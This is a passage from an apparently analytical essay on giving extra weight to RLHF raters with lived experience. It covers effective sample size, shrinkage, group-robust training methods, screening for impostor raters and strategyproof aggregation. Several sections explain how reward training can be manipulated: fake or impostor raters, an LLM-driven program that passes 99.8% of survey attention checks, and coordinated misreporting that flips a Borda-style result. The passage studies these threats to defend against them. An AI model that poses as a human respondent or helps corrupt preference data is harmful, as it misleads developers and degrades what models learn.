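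A question like "Is this comment toxic?" combines several questions. Goyal's raters received a definition that covered rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion. A platform could check raters' predictions about whether people will leave against what users did next. But whether a comment is unreasonable depends partly on values, and many people will never agree on it. A developer who asks about these separately can test whether experienced raters are better at predicting who leaves without having to settle which comments are unreasonable.

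Chatbot answers can be divided in the same way. Some questions are about what will happen to the user, such as whether a harassed woman will feel blamed, or whether keeping dated notes will help her complaint. Experienced raters may predict these things better than other people. Whether she should complain when a colleague could lose his job is partly a moral question, and later events won't show which raters were right.

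### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies had raters with and without relevant experience judge the same items and then compared their judgements with what later happened to the people affected. Harassment at work would be a good subject for such an experiment, and safer to begin with than stalking, where a follow-up message could endanger a user whose former partner reads her phone.

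The developer would recruit women who have been harassed at work, women who have not, and men with and without that experience. Comparing raters of the same gender would separate the effect of harassment from that of gender. A fifth group, made up of caseworkers, would show whether people can learn the same things through their jobs. Everyone would choose between the same pairs of answers to several hundred questions, without knowing how the other groups chose.

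Most of these pairs would probably be uninformative because the groups would prefer the same answer. The developer could set those aside and test the pairs on which, say, the women who had been harassed chose differently from the women who had not. When a user who had agreed to take part asked a similar question, the chatbot would pick at random between the two groups' choices. The developer would ask her soon afterwards whether the answer had made her feel blamed. A few months later, it would ask what she had done and whether the harassment had stopped.

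The test could be fairly small. Suppose 30% of users who received the inexperienced women's choice felt blamed, compared with 20% of those who received the experienced women's choice. With about 290 users in each group, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. In practice, the test would need somewhat more users, because those who receive the same answer are likely to react similarly. Spreading users over many questions would limit the effect of a few unusual answers on the result.

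The outcomes may conflict, so the developer should choose which ones to use before it sees any results. For example, an answer might hurt a woman at first but lead her to keep the notes that later win her case. If the women with experience of harassment were better at predicting hurt but no better at predicting what stops harassment, they should get extra weight only when the rating is about hurt.

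Some pairs of answers would be too dangerous to test on users. If any group warned that an answer could get someone attacked or sacked, the developer should leave that pair out and test the raters' predictions on records of past cases instead. Experience might matter most for these answers, so an experiment limited to safe pairs could greatly underestimate how much it helps.

The developer would need more data to set the size of the weight, because that requires knowing which answer in each pair was better. With 290 users per answer, 100 pairs would require 58,000 users, a number only a widely used chatbot would have. If the experienced women then picked the better answer 70% of the time and the others 60%, Nitzan and Paroush's formula would give each experienced rater about twice the weight of each other rater, assuming the raters made their mistakes independently.

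## When extra weight for a small group becomes noise

Even if an experiment shows that people with relevant experience judge better, a developer may have very few such raters. OpenAI had about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, so probably at most one of them would have had an experience shared by 3% of people.

Pollsters have the same problem. In 2016, a University of Southern California and Los Angeles Times poll mostly showed Donald Trump ahead of Hillary Clinton when other major polls did not. Techdirt's *How One Young Black Man Supporting Trump Massively Skews The LA Times* (2016) quotes a New York Times report that one of the poll's roughly 3,000 panelists, a 19-year-old Black Trump supporter in Illinois, sometimes had 30 times the average weight. He could improve Trump's national margin by a point on his own. That October, the Los Angeles Times replied that weighting did not fully explain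 the poll's results. Still, giving one panelist more weight doesn't make his answers a reliable measure of what young Black men think.

### What unequal weights cost

The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the precision lost when some people count more than others:

effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Here w_i is the weight of rater i. The result is the number of equally weighted raters who would give an equally precise estimate.

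Suppose 1,000 raters compare the same two answers about stalking, and 30 of them have been stalked. If each of the 30 gets a weight of ten and everyone else a weight of one, the weights add up to 1,270 and their squares to 3,970. The 30 then hold 24% of the total weight. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision, is 1,270²/3,970, or about 406. If the 30 are to hold half the total weight, each needs a weight of about 32, and the effective sample size falls to about 116, even though the developer has paid 1,000 raters.

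The formula assumes that every rater's judgements are equally noisy. If people who have been stalked make fewer mistakes on this question, giving them extra weight loses less precision than the formula implies, and may even improve it. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* gives a similar warning about surveys that deliberately link the weights to what they measure. A low effective sample size is therefore a reason to check the weights, but not proof that they are wrong.

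Extra weight also can't reduce the uncertainty about what the small group thinks. If the 30 split evenly between the two answers, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/30), or about 18 percentage points, even if each vote is counted ten times. Support for answer A among all people who have been stalked could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%.

1,000 raters would rarely all judge the same item. If each labels 50 comparisons that nobody else sees, the 30 who have been stalked cover 1,500 of the 50,000 comparisons, or 3%. Even with five randomly chosen raters per comparison, 86% of comparisons would have no rater who had been stalked. The reward model can apply what it learns from the 30 to similar items, but it may also learn their mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that reward models tend to memorise errors in their training data.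 Its automatic check flagged 39% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's 2022 project, as possibly mislabelled. Some of those are presumably honest disagreements, but giving raters extra weight would magnify any real mistakes in their labels.

### When is the extra noise worth it?

Weighting reduces bias if raters with relevant experience judge differently in a way that ought to count. If the number of raters is fixed and all are equally noisy, it adds variance either way. *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* (Little and Vartivarian, 2005) shows that survey weights reduce bias substantially only when the trait they are based on is related to the answers. Little, Lewitzky and Heeringa (1997) found that the weights in a national survey of mental disorders had only modest effects on the estimates but greatly increased their variance unless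 the researchers trimmed the largest weights. Weighting raters could easily have the same result, since the average differences between Goyal's rater pools were mostly small.

A simple case shows how large the difference between the groups has to be. Suppose a pool of n raters contains n_E experienced raters and n_O others. The experienced raters are a fraction f of the pool but should have a fraction s of the weight. Let d be the true difference between the two groups' rates of preferring answer A, and let v be the variance of a single vote, which is about 0.25 when opinion is fairly evenly divided.

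Equal votes then have a bias of (s − f)d and a variance of v/n. The correct weights have no bias and a variance of v/n_eff, where n_eff is the effective sample size. A standard measure of expected error is the squared bias plus the variance, and by that measure weighting is better if

(s − f)² d² > v (1/n_eff − 1/n)

Putting Kish's formula into the right-hand side turns it into (s − f)² × v(1/n_E + 1/n_O). The factor (s − f)² cancels, which leaves

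d² > v (1/n_E + 1/n_O)

The right-hand side is the variance of the measured difference between the groups. So weighting helps if the true difference is larger than the standard error of the measured one. With 30 experienced raters and 970 others, the true difference has to exceed 9.3 percentage points, and with 300 and 700 it has to exceed 3.5. This threshold doesn't depend on how much extra weight the group ought to have.

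The developer can also reduce the expected error by giving the group part of the extra weight, rather than all or none of it. If the 30 raters ought to have half the total weight and the true difference is 10 points, the expected error is smallest when they have 28%. Each of them would then have a weight of about 13, rather than the 32 needed to give them half.

Little and Vartivarian suggest a cruder compromise, in which researchers estimate the error with and without weights for each survey question and use the version with the lower error. In their simulations, this gave somewhat better results than weighting everything. A developer could make the same choice for each topic, so that people who had been stalked got extra weight on answers about restraining orders but perhaps not on answers about blocking a phone number.

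### Shrinkage

The developer doesn't know the true difference, and an estimate from 30 people may be far off. Shrinkage deals with this by pulling a small group's result towards the overall average, and pulling harder when the group has less data. The fraction of the observed difference that the group keeps is

d² / (d² + v/n_E)

where d is now the typical size of the true differences between groups and the overall average. The table takes d as 10 percentage points. In the last column, 60% of all raters prefer answer A but only 40% of the group does.

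| Raters in the group | Difference kept | Estimated support for A in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 57% |
| 30 | 55% | 49% |
| 300 | 92% | 42% |

With five raters, a 20-point difference is probably mostly luck, so the estimate stays close to everyone else's. With 300 it is probably real.

The obvious objection is that this pulls a minority's ratings back towards the majority's, when the minority was supposed to catch what the majority misses. This affects the smallest groups most, and they may be small only because the developer didn't recruit more of their members. Gordon and colleagues raised a similar concern about jury learning, where a seat for a small group might mostly reflect other people's opinions.

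Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, and its effect fades as the group supplies more data. An unshrunk estimate could misrepresent the group just as badly by exaggerating how unusual it is. But shrinkage can make estimates less accurate for a very distinctive group. With these numbers, it reduces the expected error for a group of 30 only if the group's true difference from everyone else is below about 17 points. If people who have been stalked really differ by 30 points, shrinkage would hide nearly half of that difference.

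It would be better for the developer to choose d separately for each kind of question. If earlier studies show that experienced raters typically differ from the whole pool by 20 points on questions about stalkers' behaviour, a group of 30 should keep 83% of its observed difference on those questions. The developer could also shrink the group's result towards that of people with similar experiences, such as other victims of harassment, instead of towards the whole pool.

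Shrinkage applies only to the estimate of what a group thinks. If fairness requires giving the group more weight, the developer can shrink the estimate first and then apply that weight.

### Methods that protect small groups in training

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) changes the training process so that the majority's preferences don't override those of small groups. It learns a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to raise the expected reward of whichever group is worst off. It doesn't need group labels, because it can sort raters by their choices.

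Chakraborty and colleagues found that a single reward model trained on equal numbers from two groups predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, this fell to 42%, worse than guessing. In one test, MaxMin-RLHF's answers beat the starting model's 60% of the time by the second group's standards, compared with 45% for a model trained on the ten-to-one data. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal numbers of each group, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model that also did, which scored 52%. GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the results, and there were only 50 test prompts.

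MaxMin-RLHF does less well when the worst-off group is also small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the minority had to supply roughly 20% of the data before the method came close to treating the groups equally. The known upper limit on the error in a group's reward model is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data from that group, so a group with a hundredth as much data as another has a limit ten times as high.

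Their alternative learns a set of features from everyone's ratings and uses each group's own ratings only to estimate how much each feature matters to that group. Like shrinkage, this lets the estimates for a small group draw on everyone else's ratings. The table shows how well the resulting models satisfied the simulated minority on two tasks.

| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, shared features | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared features |
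|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Borrowing from the majority's data helped on film reviews at every minority share tested, but on maths it did slightly worse once the minority supplied 20% of the data, perhaps because a group with enough data of its own has less to gain from other people's. The researchers also gave both groups a common preference, such as for brevity or correct answers, which the shared features could capture. Survivors who disagree with everyone else about what makes an answer good would benefit less.

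Another difficulty with MaxMin-RLHF is deciding which group is worst off. Raters' choices reveal only the gaps between scores, so one group's scores could all be five points too high without changing any prediction of what its raters would choose. That group would then look well off, and training would focus on another group. The developer has to put the groups' scores on a common scale, which raters' choices alone don't provide.

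*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method aims to minimise the loss of the group whose choices the model predicts worst. For each comparison, it raises the weight of the rater's group according to the size of the loss, with a correction so that small groups aren't at a disadvantage. It then rescales all the weights and updates the model.

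In simulations with 300 comparisons, this method reduced the worst group's loss more than weighting groups by the inverse of their size. It also improved results for the worst-served groups on survey answers from five countries. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be too cautious, lowering average performance to help one group, and that it helps little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. They also give the model the group each prompt comes from. That suits a chatbot that tailors its answers to each country, but it doesn't settle what a chatbot should tell a user when survivors and other raters disagree.

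A high loss can also have causes that more weight won't fix. If a group splits 50–50 on every comparison, the lowest possible average loss is ln 2, or 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a group that always splits 90–10. The method would keep adding weight to the divided group even though there was nothing more to learn from it. A group that clicked at random would also get extra weight.

Fairness-constrained reward models limit the differences between groups instead of focusing on the group with the worst results. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, minimise the ordinary loss while keeping certain gaps between groups within a chosen tolerance. One version requires the model to give each group's actual choices about the same average probability. Another compares groups separately for cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong, and a third compares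 them within categories such as age or education.

The researchers trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on multiple-choice questions that check whether a model relies on stereotypes. With the first constraint, the bias score of one small Google model fell from 14.7 to 6.8 on questions with too little information to answer, while its accuracy stayed almost the same. All three constraints reduced this score for all three models. But the researchers compared the results with the original language models, not with reward models trained on PRISM without constraints, so some of the improvement may have come from the ratings rather than the constraints. The test also doesn't measure whether a reward model has learned what a minority of raters knows.

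The guarantee for this method includes an error term that grows as the smallest group shrinks, and it roughly triples when that group has a tenth as many people. A developer could also satisfy the first constraint by making the model worse at predicting the majority's ratings, which would help nobody. If the minority's ratings are full of mistakes, the constraint pushes the model to match them as closely as it would match accurate ones.

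Raters can also give bad data deliberately, including people who falsely claim to belong to the group. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that raters can sometimes get a result they prefer from MaxMin-RLHF by misreporting their preferences. With another method, which maximises average welfare, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The paper proposes estimating each rater's reward function separately and taking the median, so that no one person can move the result far. But 30 honest raters out of 1,000 would hardly move the median either, so this protection also limits the influence of the minority that the other methods try to help.

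### What a developer can do

The best remedy is to recruit more people with the relevant experience. Adding 270 of them to the original 1,000 raters, while still giving the group half the total weight, would raise the effective sample size from 116 to 917. If the developer can choose the whole pool, and all raters cost the same and are equally noisy, the result is most precise when the group's share of the raters matches its intended share of the weight, so every rater can have a weight of one.

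When experienced raters are hard to recruit, routing makes better use of those available. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 comparisons concern stalking. Random assignment would send about 30 of those to someone who has been stalked. The 30 experienced raters label 1,500 comparisons between them, so the developer could instead send them all 1,000 and use their remaining 500 labels for second opinions.

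Collecting 1,500 judgements from 30 people would still give the opinions of only 30 people. CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* explains that clustering usually reduces the effective sample size, and one person's judgements form a cluster. If any two judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,500 judgements are equivalent to about 254 independent ones.

Developers can also cap the weights, as survey statisticians often do. With a cap of five, the 30 raters would hold 13% of the total weight and the effective sample size would be 729. Capping reduces noise but introduces some bias. Developers should choose the cap before seeing which answers win, so that they can't pick one that gives the result they want. *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates* (Chen, Elliott and colleagues) also reviews ways to smooth the weights or model people's answers directly,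 which may work better than a fixed cap.

Finally, a developer should report an interval for each group's preference and check whether the weighted result stays the same throughout that interval. In the example about leaving a violent partner, ten survivors all chose answer B, and giving each a weight of ten was enough to overturn the other 90 raters' choice of A. But with only ten survivors, the 95% interval for the share who prefer B runs from 69% to 100%. If the survivors' 100 units of weight split 69 to 31, A would win by 121 to 69. The developer should ask more survivors before letting the extra weight reverse the result.

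## How a claim of lived experience could be checked, and how it could be gamed

Asking more survivors helps only if the people who answer are survivors. A developer that gives survivors' ratings extra weight, or offers survivors paid work that other people can't get, gives people without the experience a reason to claim it.

A rater who says she has been stalked is claiming that she is a real person rather than a program or someone's second account, that she belongs to the group the developer wants to hear from, and that she was stalked. If her ratings are to count for more, she must also have learned something from the experience. Most checks test only the first two claims. A passport shows that she is a real person and a charity's membership card shows that she belongs to the group, but neither shows whether she was stalked or what she learned from it. To find out what she learned, a developer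 would have to use seed questions.

### How often people lie to get in

Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility* describes a randomised survey experiment in which payment led people to lie about whether they qualified, but the size of the payment made no difference. According to Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie*, between 10% and 23% of participants misled the researchers about their eligibility for the survey on flu vaccination. A developer therefore probably can't prevent false claims of lived experience by paying raters less.

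*Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2016) reports four studies on Mechanical Turk in which a substantial number of workers misstated facts such as their demographics or the products they owned when they knew what would qualify them. The problem is worst for rare groups. The paper warns that even if most people answer the screening question honestly, a large proportion of those who claim to belong to a rare group can be impostors.

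Bell and Gift (2022), in *Fraud in Online Surveys*, hired a well-known market research firm to survey current and former members of the US Army. They judged 81.8% of the respondents invalid. About 43% failed a question about who salutes first, which soldiers learn in basic training. Another 36% answered it correctly but described careers that federal law or Army rules make impossible, and 3% described very unlikely ones. The survey more likely attracted people who look for paid surveys than a cross-section of the public. Only about 7% of Americans have served in any branch of the military, so in a cross-section, as many as a third of those who never served would have had to lie to produce this result. Some people also appear to have taken the survey repeatedly, since Bell and Gift found at least 73 suspicious repeats.

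Health researchers have the same problem, but nobody knows how common it is. *Imposter Participants in Online Nursing Research* (Gray, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 23 studies that described ways of dealing with impostors. Eighteen of the studies had found impostors, who made up between 3% and 94% of participants. Researchers who have been deceived are probably more likely to write about it, so these figures can't be applied to studies in general. Money is the usual motive but not the only one. In a survey of LGBTQ+ parents, impostors left offensive comments and criticised the question about gender identity. Someone who wants chatbots to treat harassment complaints with more suspicion would also have a reason to pose as a victim.

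*A call for action on imposter participants*, an editorial on youth mental health research, counts people who exaggerate a real experience as impostors, along with those who invent one. It also warns that impostors may turn up in paid advisory roles, so a developer who asks affected people to write rules has the same problem as one who gives their ratings more weight.

### Why most claimants can be false when most people are honest

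Suppose 200 of 10,000 raters (2%) have been stalked, and all 200 say so. If 3% of the other 9,800 falsely say the same, that adds 294 people, and only 40% of the 494 claimants have actually been stalked. If 10% lied, as at the lower end of the flu vaccination study, that share would be 17%. If 20% of raters had been stalked, a 3% rate of false claims would leave the share at 89%.

The developer now tests claimants on things that people who have been stalked tend to know. If 90% of the genuine claimants and 20% of the impostors pass, 180 genuine people and about 59 impostors remain, and the genuine share rises to 75%. Genuine claimants are 4.5 times as likely to pass, so passing multiplies the odds that a claimant is genuine by 4.5. But if AI help lets 90% of impostors pass too, the genuine share stays at 40%, and the developer has still turned away 20 people who had been stalked.

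False claims hide the difference that the weighting was supposed to capture. Suppose people who have been stalked prefer answer B 30 percentage points more often than other raters do, and impostors rate like everyone else. If only 40% of the raters who say they have been stalked are telling the truth, the measured difference is 12 points. If the impostors have an agenda, the measured difference could disappear or reverse.

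### Programs that pass as people

AI help would probably defeat such a test. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes surveys by itself. A prompt of about 500 words gave it an age, income, education and home state. The program kept a record of its earlier answers, moved the mouse as a person would, and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When given tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, it declined 97.7% of the time. The program used o4-mini, which newer models have since surpassed.

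Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents each on average. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. With extra weight, a similar attack on a reward model would need fewer fake accounts, since a fake survivor with a weight of ten counts as much as ten ordinary fake accounts.

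Such programs still seem to be rare on most survey platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a person. On Mechanical Turk, it flagged about 16% of 400. Its detector had correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. The flagged responses were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots. Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, paid for the study and built the detector. Westwood objects that the company has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test its detector.

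Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood showed only that a program can complete a survey once someone gives it the link. To work on a managed platform, it would also have to build up an account history and avoid detection over many surveys. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction seems right. It is less reassuring about claims of lived experience, because the most likely impostor is a real person with a real account who asks a chatbot what a stalking survivor would say. Platforms' identity checks don't catch such a person. Westwood cites a 2024 sample of Prolific participants in which 34.3% said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

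Software that detects AI-written text is unlikely to catch careful impostors. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily spotted simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against programs that imitated a whole person. Combining clues from respondents' behaviour raised the average detection score by 0.14, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although careful instructions to the AI could hide individual clues. Many researchers still judge by style. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online said they had seen AI-written ones. Most of the 44 had noticed an AI-like style, and only five had used a detection tool. Judging by style could also exclude a survivor who uses a chatbot to correct her English.

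### Checks a rater can pass from a keyboard

The easiest precaution is to ask every rater about 20 different experiences without saying which ones matter. *MTurk Character Misrepresentation* (Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer, 2017) recommends asking people about themselves in one survey, when they have nothing to gain by lying, and inviting those who qualify to a later one. Developers who employ raters for months could easily do this after hiring them. The answers would still be unverified, but fewer people would have a reason to lie. Some raters who have the relevant experience would not disclose it, because they see no reason to tell an employer that, for example, they were stalked.

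The answer to a screening question may not stay secret. Partway through the first round of Bell and Gift's survey, the share of respondents who passed the saluting question but described an impossible career jumped from 15% to 66%. Respondents may have been sharing the answer or retaking the survey. In that round, a wrong answer ended the survey at once, so people could tell which question they had failed. In the second round, the survey continued for a while after a wrong answer. Assuming that everyone who failed the question was an impostor, Bell and Gift's figures imply that about 63% of the invalid respondents passed it in the first round and 21% in the second.

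A developer can also ask raters about something that doesn't exist. CloudResearch's *Data Quality* notes that researchers in the 1970s found a small but consistent number of people who claimed to take imaginary drugs. Such questions catch careless liars and people who say yes to everything. They probably wouldn't catch a program like Westwood's, which never answered that it had visited the moon or that it lived in an invented town.

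Repeating a question weeks later catches people who forget their story. In *Too little, too late*, a study of young adults with migraine, researchers judged two of the three people in one focus group to be impostors because their introductions didn't match the forms they had filled in. Another check is to ask for two facts that must agree. *Development and Validation of the Military Minority Stress Scale* required service members' rank to match their pay grade. These questions take minutes to answer, but they can wrongly exclude people who have poor memories or who now remember a frightening event differently. An impostor who keeps notes will pass, and so will a program that stores its answers.

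A stricter check is to test insider knowledge. In *Using Military Screening Questions to Anonymously Recruit Post-9/11 Era Service Members*, Tannahill and Blais (2024) used four questions about military life to recruit survivors of military sexual assault for an anonymous survey. Someone guessing at random had a 0.16% chance of passing. The questions screened out 1,450 people, and the researchers recruited 200 women and 200 men in about six weeks, at an average cost of $20 each. But the questions tested only for military service, so a veteran who had never been sexually assaulted would have passed easily.

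Tannahill and Blais also point to the participants' high rates of probable post-traumatic stress, depression and suicide risk as a sign that the screening worked. That is weak evidence, because impostors may exaggerate their symptoms. In a study summarised by Physician's Weekly, people who said they took medication for diabetes or pain had to upload a photo of it. Those whose photos looked inauthentic reported poorer physical health and passed fewer attention tests than the others.

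Soldiers are unusually easy to test because the Army teaches all of them the same rules, whereas stalking victims have no shared training. Most of what nearly all victims know is in charity leaflets, which impostors can read, and many genuine victims would get more obscure questions wrong. It may therefore be hard to write a stalking test that 90% of genuine victims pass and 80% of impostors fail, even if no impostor asks a chatbot for the answers.

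### Checks that depend on somebody else

Documents are harder to fake than answers. For *Use of a Large Language Model to Reveal Narrative Architectures*, researchers checked discharge papers or identity cards to verify that 106 participants were veterans. Similarly, a stalking victim could show a court order, and a patient could show a hospital letter. A genuine document shows that an institution recorded an event, which is good evidence that the event happened but not that the rater learned from it. People can forge or borrow documents, and someone has to inspect them. The developer would also have to store very private papers or find a way to avoid keeping them.

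Digital credentials could avoid most of that storage. A clinic would sign an electronic statement about a patient, who would keep it on her phone. When a developer asked, the phone would prove that a recognised clinic had signed the statement "has had chemotherapy" without revealing her name, her type of cancer or her date of birth. A well-designed credential would also stop her from using the statement for two accounts. But credentials would not help people who were never patients at a clinic, or whose clinic is unwilling to issue one. A patient could also lend her phone to a friend.

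Vouching relies on people who already know the rater. *Managing Sophisticated Fraud in Online Research* (Mozaffarian, Norris and Kenney, 2025) describes a study of advertising on children's devices that offered parents up to $70 to take part. When the researchers recruited only online, 3.5% of the 879 responses came from eligible people. After they switched to flyers in local childcare programmes and similar places, 64.5% of 228 responses did. Fraudulent responses surged again when a childcare worker tried to help by posting about the study on a public page. The researchers couldn't independently confirm which responses were fraudulent, but the difference is too large for a few misclassified responses to explain.

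A developer could ask a domestic violence service to invite former clients to rate answers under code numbers. Only the service would know who they were. This is probably the best single check for experiences that leave no paperwork, but it takes staff time, which the developer should pay for. It also leaves out people who never sought help or who left the service on bad terms. Staff might invite the clients they find most agreeable, and clients who recruit other clients might invite their friends.

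Interviews let a developer ask follow-up questions. In *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media*, researchers suspected seven people in their first two British focus groups, partly because they seemed unfamiliar with British supermarkets. The researchers sensibly decided that keeping a camera off, or asking about payment, was not by itself a reason to exclude anyone. *‘Imposter participants’ in online qualitative research* (Ridge, Bullock and colleagues, 2023) and *Navigating the challenges of imposter participants in online qualitative research* (Sharma, McPhail and colleagues, 2024) both describe impostors who turned up to live conversations. A chatbot can now suggest answers while the interviewer is speaking.

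Half-hour interviews with all 494 claimants in the earlier example would take about 250 hours. The bigger problem may be that genuine survivors would have to describe the worst period of their lives to a stranger who is looking for signs of lying. Someone who becomes distressed or speaks flatly could fail because she doesn't match the interviewer's idea of a victim. Gray and colleagues describe a protocol for research with LGBTQ people in which researchers bring in members of the group as advisers and try out the screening questions on them first, which should reduce such mistakes.

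A developer could instead compare a claimant's ratings with those of people it has already verified. This requires no documents or painful questions, and it comes closest to testing what the claimant learned. But it would need a lot of data. If verified members prefer answer B in 60% of comparisons and everyone else does in 50%, the developer would need about 160 comparisons per person to tell the two groups apart with a 10% error rate each way. The method also penalises genuine members who disagree with the others, just as agreement checks penalise raters who notice what most others miss. An impostor can pass by guessing what survivors are supposed to think.

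### Who decides who counts

Whoever runs a check gains some power to define the group. *Combating Fraudulent Participation in Urban American Indian and Alaska Native Virtual Health* reports that researchers working with these communities received over 500 fraudulent responses to an online questionnaire within 48 hours, despite a test to block automated programs. They needed some kind of check, and a developer with the same problem might ask for proof of enrolment in a tribe. But each tribe sets its own enrolment rules, so this would exclude people with Native ancestry who don't meet them.

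Whether tribal enrollment matters depends on the rater's task. A tribe should decide who qualifies to speak for it. But if the task is to judge whether an answer about hospitals reflects how staff treat Native patients, an unenrolled woman whom staff treat as Native may know as much as anyone.

Lived experience is hardest to verify when a person has no diagnosis or record. Endometriosis often takes years to diagnose, so a woman who has been in pain for five years might have nothing to show a developer. Carmita Wood had no harassment complaint on file. Tannahill and Blais chose an anonymous survey because people under-report sexual trauma when they think others could identify them, so requiring documents would have driven away some of the survivors they wanted to reach.

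Requiring records can also bias the ratings. Suppose a third of the 200 people who have been stalked have a police report. A developer who requires one would admit hardly any impostors, but would lose 133 genuine people. Those who remained would all have gone to the police and found someone willing to write a report, so they might be too optimistic about an answer that tells a frightened user to call the police.

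A developer should accept several kinds of proof, any one of which is enough. A woman without a police report could ask a support service to vouch for her, or choose an interview. People with the experience should help set the rules and hear appeals, but they shouldn't decide alone, because those already accepted can have their own reasons to keep others out. A rater who can't prove anything should still be able to rate with ordinary weight, so that doubting her claim wrongs her less and the developer can be stricter about who gets extra weight.

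### When genuine members game the system

Even after verification, a rater with real experience could misuse her position, most simply by selling her account. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker accounts for sale. An account with proof of a rare experience would presumably sell for more. Occasional video calls at unpredictable times could check that the same person is still using the account.

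Members can also exaggerate their preferences. A single choice between two answers doesn't record how strong a preference is, but a rater can overstate hers by picking the same kind of answer more often across many similar comparisons. Suppose four raters prefer direct answers to gentle ones 60% of the time, and a fifth prefers gentle ones 70% of the time. If the developer fits a separate reward function to each person, the reward gap in favour of directness is 0.41 for each of the four and −0.85 for the fifth. The average is 0.15, so direct answers score higher. If the fifth rater instead chooses gentle answers 99% of the time, her gap becomes −4.6 and the average falls to −0.59, so gentle answers score higher. The median is 0.41 in both cases, because a rater who is already below the median can't lower it by moving further down.

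Raters can still have an incentive to lie when everyone's comparisons are pooled into one reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that reward learning can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win across all voters. Say 55 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, A, C. A wins 155 contests and B wins 145. If 11 of the 45 falsely rank C, everyone's last choice, above A, then A drops to 144 and B wins. Those 11 raters could coordinate in a private chat group, and each of their ratings would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

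Kleine Buening and colleagues give an even smaller example, with two raters. One cares only about directness and the other only about warmth. Answer A has half a unit of each quality, and B has three quarters of a unit of directness and no warmth. If both raters report honestly, A wins with a total score of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes directness, her reported score for A falls to zero. A's total drops to 0.5, so B wins. Her lie raises the value she gets from the winning answer from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other rater's from 0.5 to zero.

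A training method is strategyproof if no rater can ever do better by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves only 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. The theorem implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options, and either can be very bad for everyone else.

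Their median method reduces the gain from lying to a level small enough to ignore, but doesn't eliminate it. The most a rater can gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The drawback is that the median isn't the average, although the difference shrinks as more raters join. Another source of error grows with the number of raters unless each supplies more comparisons. The proof also assumes that a developer can adjust each quality of an answer independently, which is doubtful for directness and warmth because blunter answers are often colder.

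A median across all raters would largely ignore a small group of survivors, so a developer could take separate medians for them and for everyone else, then combine the two with fixed weights. No single survivor could then gain much by exaggerating. Fake accounts would also be less useful than if each survivor's rating had its own weight, because adding members to the group would not increase its total influence. But this works only if most people in the group are survivors. If only 40% are, the impostors can control the group's median.

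### Paying people to be honest

A developer can pay raters so that they earn more by being honest, instead of limiting the effect of lies. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes a system in which workers who report truthfully gain more influence or payment over time than those who don't. Older methods, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) connects to RLHF, reward honest opinions even when nobody knows the right answer.

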